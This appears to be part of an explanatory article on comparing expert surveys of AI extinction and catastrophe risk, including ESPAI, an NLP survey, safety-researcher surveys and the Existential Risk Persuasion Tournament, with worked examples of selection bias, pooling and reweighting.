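| ESPAI 2022 and the NLP survey | 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance; 36% called a catastrophe plausible | Date | Population, recruitment, question | A substantial minority in both fields took the possibility of disaster seriously |
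| Zhang and colleagues (2019) and ESPAI (2016 and 2022) | Median 2%; median 5% both times | Venues, nearly the same question | Date, who replied | Medians can differ by three points without a change of venue or question |
| Safety surveys of 2020 and 2021 | Median 10%; median 30% on the question about AI systems' behaviour | Many of the people invited | Question, answer format, some organisations | Surveys of one community can differ by 20 points within a year |
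| ESPAI 2023 and the Harvard audience | Median 5%; median in the 40–60% band | Nearly the same question | Population, selection, date, answer format | The audience was much more worried than machine-learning authors |

The 2022 ESPAI and the NLP survey took place within weeks of each other, so news about AI can't explain much of any difference between their results. But the results don't establish that the two fields disagreed. If NLP researchers had the same views as ESPAI's respondents, the share calling a catastrophe plausible would depend on what they meant by "plausible". About 36% could have called it plausible if they required a probability somewhat above 10%, and at least half would have if 5% was enough. These figures ignore the differences between the events the two surveys asked about. The table's modest conclusion is fairly robust. A selection factor of 3 would still leave 24%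 of the machine-learning authors giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 16% of NLP researchers calling a catastrophe plausible.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues shows how much medians vary when little else does. If surveys of two different fields find medians of 2% and 5%, that difference alone is therefore not enough to conclude that people in the second field are more worried.

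Comparisons between safety researchers and machine-learning authors can depend heavily on which safety survey one uses. In 2022, the median answer to the first version of ESPAI's extinction question was 5%. Comparing that figure with the 2020 safety survey makes safety researchers look twice as worried as machine-learning authors, while comparing it with the 2021 survey makes them look six times as worried. Both comparisons support the claim that safety researchers are more worried, but neither is a good estimate of how much more.

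The gap at Harvard is too large for the changes to the question to explain easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 57% of attendees put the risk at 40% or higher before the event, while only 26% of respondents to the 2024 ESPAI put it at 25% or higher. Even the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded is unlikely to explain this. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% can consistently give 50% under that assumption only if they think there is at most a 10% chance that companies will be left alone (because 5% divided by 10% is 50%). Few ESPAI respondents are likely to have been that confident that someone would intervene.

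### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey team can remove two of the four sources of difference by asking several groups the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this with 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people who had predicted events such as foreign election results with unusual accuracy in earlier research.

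The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert and 4.75% for the median expert on existential risk in general. The table compares superforecasters with specialists on several questions, using figures from 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the tournament's organisers. In the rows that cover risk from any cause, the specialists are all the experts in the tournament.

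| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Something outside human control, such as an asteroid, causes human extinction | 0.004% | About the same |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

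The organisers spent about six months writing detailed definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. Together they wrote several million words explaining their answers.

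The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The question and the date therefore can't explain the gap, which leaves the kind of person in each group and how the organisers found them.

### How the tournament found its experts

There is no list of experts on existential risk to sample from, so the organisers wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, asked their own contacts to forward the invitation, and advertised. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. The pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000. About 500 people applied, and research assistants then judged which were experts and in what fields.

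In the interview, the economist Ezra Karger calls the participants "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning whoever was available and willing. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some groups were also very small. The organisers' report lists 32 AI experts and 15 experts on existential risk in general, so the difference between 3% and 4.75% could easily be due to chance.

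Selection could in principle explain much of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. If three quarters of the AI experts in the tournament gave more than 0.38%, and AI experts with such views were three times as likely to take part as the others, the median for all AI experts would be about 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters'. A factor of 3 is hard to believe for ESPAI, which had a vague invitation and a 16-minute questionnaire, but easier to believe for the tournament, which asked people to spend months thinking about existential risks.

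ESPAI gives some reason to doubt that selection explains everything, since its medians for extinction or disempowerment that summer were 5% and 10%. The comparison is imperfect because ESPAI's question also counted disempowerment and had no deadline, but the typical machine-learning author probably put extinction by 2100 higher than the typical superforecaster did.

A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected that the superforecasters and the experts differed in personality. Superforecasters were used to spending their free time on forecasting tournaments, but joining one was a stranger decision for an expert. The reader thought the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity, and pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the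 superforecasters. This is speculation, since the organisers would have needed a personality test to check it. A useful comparison, which the reader also proposed, would be to ask academics who work on neither forecasting nor existential risk to make the same commitment. If their estimates were also high, willingness to join such a project would be a more likely explanation for the experts' high estimates than expertise.

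Superforecasters are a selected group too. They qualified by accurately forecasting events over the next year or two, usually on subjects with many precedents, and nobody knows whether that skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

### Whether one group was better informed

The two groups agreed on the question about asteroids and other natural threats, which is some evidence against the simple explanation that experts give higher numbers to everything. This evidence is limited, though, because anyone can look up roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. AI and nuclear war have no such record, so a general tendency to see the world as fragile could still have affected those answers. Participants who gave high estimates for AI did tend to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war as well.

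The tournament also tested whether the two sides disagreed only because one hadn't heard the other's arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. This counts against the idea that people become as worried as the specialists once they know the arguments, but it isn't conclusive because the quality of the discussion varied. Karger said some exchanges were excellent and others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He also considers the dropouts a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the headline estimates.

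Accuracy on near-term questions doesn't show whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall.

### When the gap depends on the question

Asking two groups the same question makes a comparison between them fair, but the gap could be very different on another question. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity was four times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' was about five times theirs. Estimates therefore differed nearly as much between the two events as between the two groups.

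In a follow-up project by FRI, much of the disagreement between people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it was about timing. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at around 0.1%. The organisers then asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, which included AI killing at least half of humanity and leaving the survivors much worse off. This time the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%, according to 80,000 Hours.

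This result also rules out using the effect of a wording change in one survey to correct the results of another. The new question made the sceptics' answer about 300 times as high. It can't have done the same to the concerned group's answer, because that group would then have had to start at about 0.1%, as the sceptics did. A correction based on the sceptics would therefore be useless for the concerned group, and one based on ESPAI's respondents might be just as wrong for safety researchers.

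Better definitions won't remove all the disagreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Pooling the results

Researchers can also try to combine surveys into a single estimate of what experts think. Medical researchers often do this with drug trials, giving more weight to the trials that measure the effect more precisely. The method works best when every study estimates the same quantity, but surveys that ask different groups different questions estimate different quantities.

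Most reports about AI risk give medians, which can't be combined without the individual answers. Suppose five people in one survey answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and three people in another answer 10%, 25% and 40%. The medians are 5% and 25%, and the median of all eight answers is 6.5%. If the first five had answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 30%, their median would still be 5%, but the median of all eight would be 15%. A reader who had only the two published medians could conclude only that the combined median lies between 5% and 25%.

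Means are easier to combine, because one needs only the mean and the number of answers from each survey. In the 2024 ESPAI, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2% for extinction or disempowerment. At the 2026 summit, the mean of 59 safety leaders was 34%. If every respondent counts equally, the combined mean is

(1,489 × 18.2 + 59 × 34) / 1,548 ≈ 18.8%.

If each survey counts equally, the average is (18.2 + 34) / 2, or 26.1%. Both calculations use the same answers, so the difference of more than seven points comes entirely from the weights.

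Counting every respondent equally makes the combined result depend on how many invitations each team sent. If AI Impacts had written to a tenth as many people and received 149 answers with the same mean, the combined figure would have been 22.7%. Counting each survey equally instead gives one safety leader as much influence as 25 machine-learning authors. That might be right if safety leaders understand the risk far better, but the calculation is not evidence that they do.

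A third option is to weight each group by its size in the population one wants to describe. If there were 100 AI researchers for every safety leader, the combined mean would be about 18.4%. Weighting by size is the best way to estimate what the whole field thinks, if each survey represents its own group reasonably well. Even then, the result wouldn't be an answer to either survey's question, because the safety leaders estimated the risk from all causes and ESPAI's respondents estimated only the risk from AI.

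Weights could also depend on how well each group forecasts, but the tournament's two groups were about equally accurate on the questions settled so far, which gives little reason to favor either. The analyst also has to choose a type of average. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1.7%. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes use for small probabilities and which is based on ratios rather than differences, gives 1.1%.

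The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is a questionable reason to give those participants more weight, because people tend to assume others think as they do. If most of the answers are low, a person with a low estimate has an advantage in predicting them that is unrelated to understanding AI. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which fits this explanation.

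### Agreement and overlapping respondents

The NLP result can't go into any of these averages, because a share of people is not a probability. Suppose that a share *s* of researchers agrees that a catastrophe is plausible, and that everyone agrees if and only if they give it a probability of at least *t*. Their mean probability must then satisfy

*st* ≤ mean ≤ *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*.

If *s* is 36% and *t* is 1%, the mean could be anywhere from 0.36% to about 37%, so we could infer very little about the mean from the share even if we knew the threshold.

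Some people may also have answered more than one survey. An NLP researcher who published at NeurIPS, for example, could have taken both the NLP survey and the 2022 ESPAI. People who answer every survey on a subject probably care about it more than most, so their views may well differ from other respondents'. The 2020 and 2021 safety surveys, which had several organisations in common, collected 119 answers in total. If 20 people answered both, those answers came from 99 people. If those 20 averaged 50% and everyone else averaged 20%, the mean across people would be 26%, while the mean across answers would be 30%.

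One survey's results can influence another's even when no one takes part in both. The background material on AI risk in the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates, including survey results, and four were 5%. Participants without a firm view may have stayed close to that number. If so, agreement between the tournament and older surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if participants had not seen those results.

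### Reweighting to match the population

Reweighting is a way to make respondents resemble a population whose make-up is known. The analyst divides respondents into groups, calculates the result in each group, and averages the results according to each group's true share of the population. With two groups, the estimate is

*W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂,

where *W* is a group's share of the population and *p* is the share of its respondents who hold the opinion.

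In a hypothetical field of 1,000 academics and 1,000 industry researchers, 40% of the academics and 20% of the industry researchers are concerned about catastrophe, so the true share is 30%. Suppose 20% of the academics and 10% of the industry researchers reply to a survey, and within each group, concern doesn't affect who replies. The respondents are then 200 academics and 100 industry researchers. A third of them are concerned, which is slightly too high because academics are over-represented. Weighting the two groups equally brings the estimate back to 30%.

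Now suppose that concern also affects who replies. Among academics, 30% of concerned people and 15% of the others reply. In industry, the rates are 16% and 8%. The table shows what the survey team would see.

| Group | Concerned respondents | Other respondents | Share concerned | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 120 | 90 | 57% | 40% |
| Industry | 32 | 64 | 33% | 20% |
| All, before reweighting | 152 | 154 | 50% | 30% |
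| All, after reweighting | – | – | 45% | 30% |

Reweighting removes about 5 of the 20 points of error. The rest remains because, within each group, concerned people were twice as likely to reply as others. The team couldn't detect this from its own data, since the reweighted sample would match the population on every trait the team had checked.

Reweighting works better when it uses a trait closely connected with people's opinions about AI risk. The tournament's organisers recorded one such trait by asking participants whether they had been to an effective altruism meetup. If 42% of the experts in the sample had been to one, but only 10% of all comparable experts had, giving attendees less weight would probably remove a good deal of bias. But nobody has counted how many AI experts go to such meetups. National statistics offices publish figures on age and sex, and conferences publish some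 on country and employer, but there are no official figures for the traits that matter most here.

### Designing surveys for comparison

Survey teams could solve some of these problems with little extra work by reusing one another's questions. AI Impacts could show the NLP survey's catastrophe statement to a random tenth of ESPAI's respondents, who would also answer the usual extinction question. A tenth of 2,778 respondents is about 278 people, enough for a margin of error of about six points on the share who agree. By comparing each person's two answers, the team could see roughly what probability machine-learning authors have in mind when they start to call a catastrophe plausible. The reused question would need the same answer options as the original, because answer options can also affect the results.

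Each survey could also include a question with a fairly well-known answer, such as the chance of a large asteroid impact this century. If safety researchers and machine-learning authors gave similar answers to it but different answers about AI, a general habit of giving high numbers would be a less likely explanation for the difference. Where question format is known to affect answers, a team can use both formats in every round, as Grace and colleagues did with their timing questions.

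Readers also need to know how each team chose the people it invited. A published sampling frame would include the rule for inclusion, the number of people who met it, and how many received a working invitation. For a community without an obvious list of members, such as AI safety, a team could publish the organisations it covered and how many people it invited at each. Readers could then work out how much one organisation affects the average, as they can for Bensinger's survey.

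Publishing individual answers would let others calculate combined medians, but it can conflict with promises of privacy, especially in a group as small as the 59 people at the summit. A compromise is to publish how many answers fall in each range of probabilities, using narrow ranges at the low end, where most answers about extinction lie. Asking respondents which earlier surveys they had taken would let analysts estimate how many people they were counting twice.

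None of this shows what non-respondents think, so teams would also have to follow up a random sample of them. This could make comparisons much more accurate. Suppose one survey has a 15% response rate and finds that 38% of respondents are concerned, while another has a 40% response rate and finds that 50% are. Each team then reaches 200 of its non-respondents and finds that 30% of the first group and 20% of the second are concerned. If those 200 are typical of the non-respondents, the estimate for the first population is 0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 30, or about 31%. For the second, it is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20, or 32%. The gap falls from 12 points to about one, with a margin of error of about six points, so the original gap would have been mostly due to who replied.
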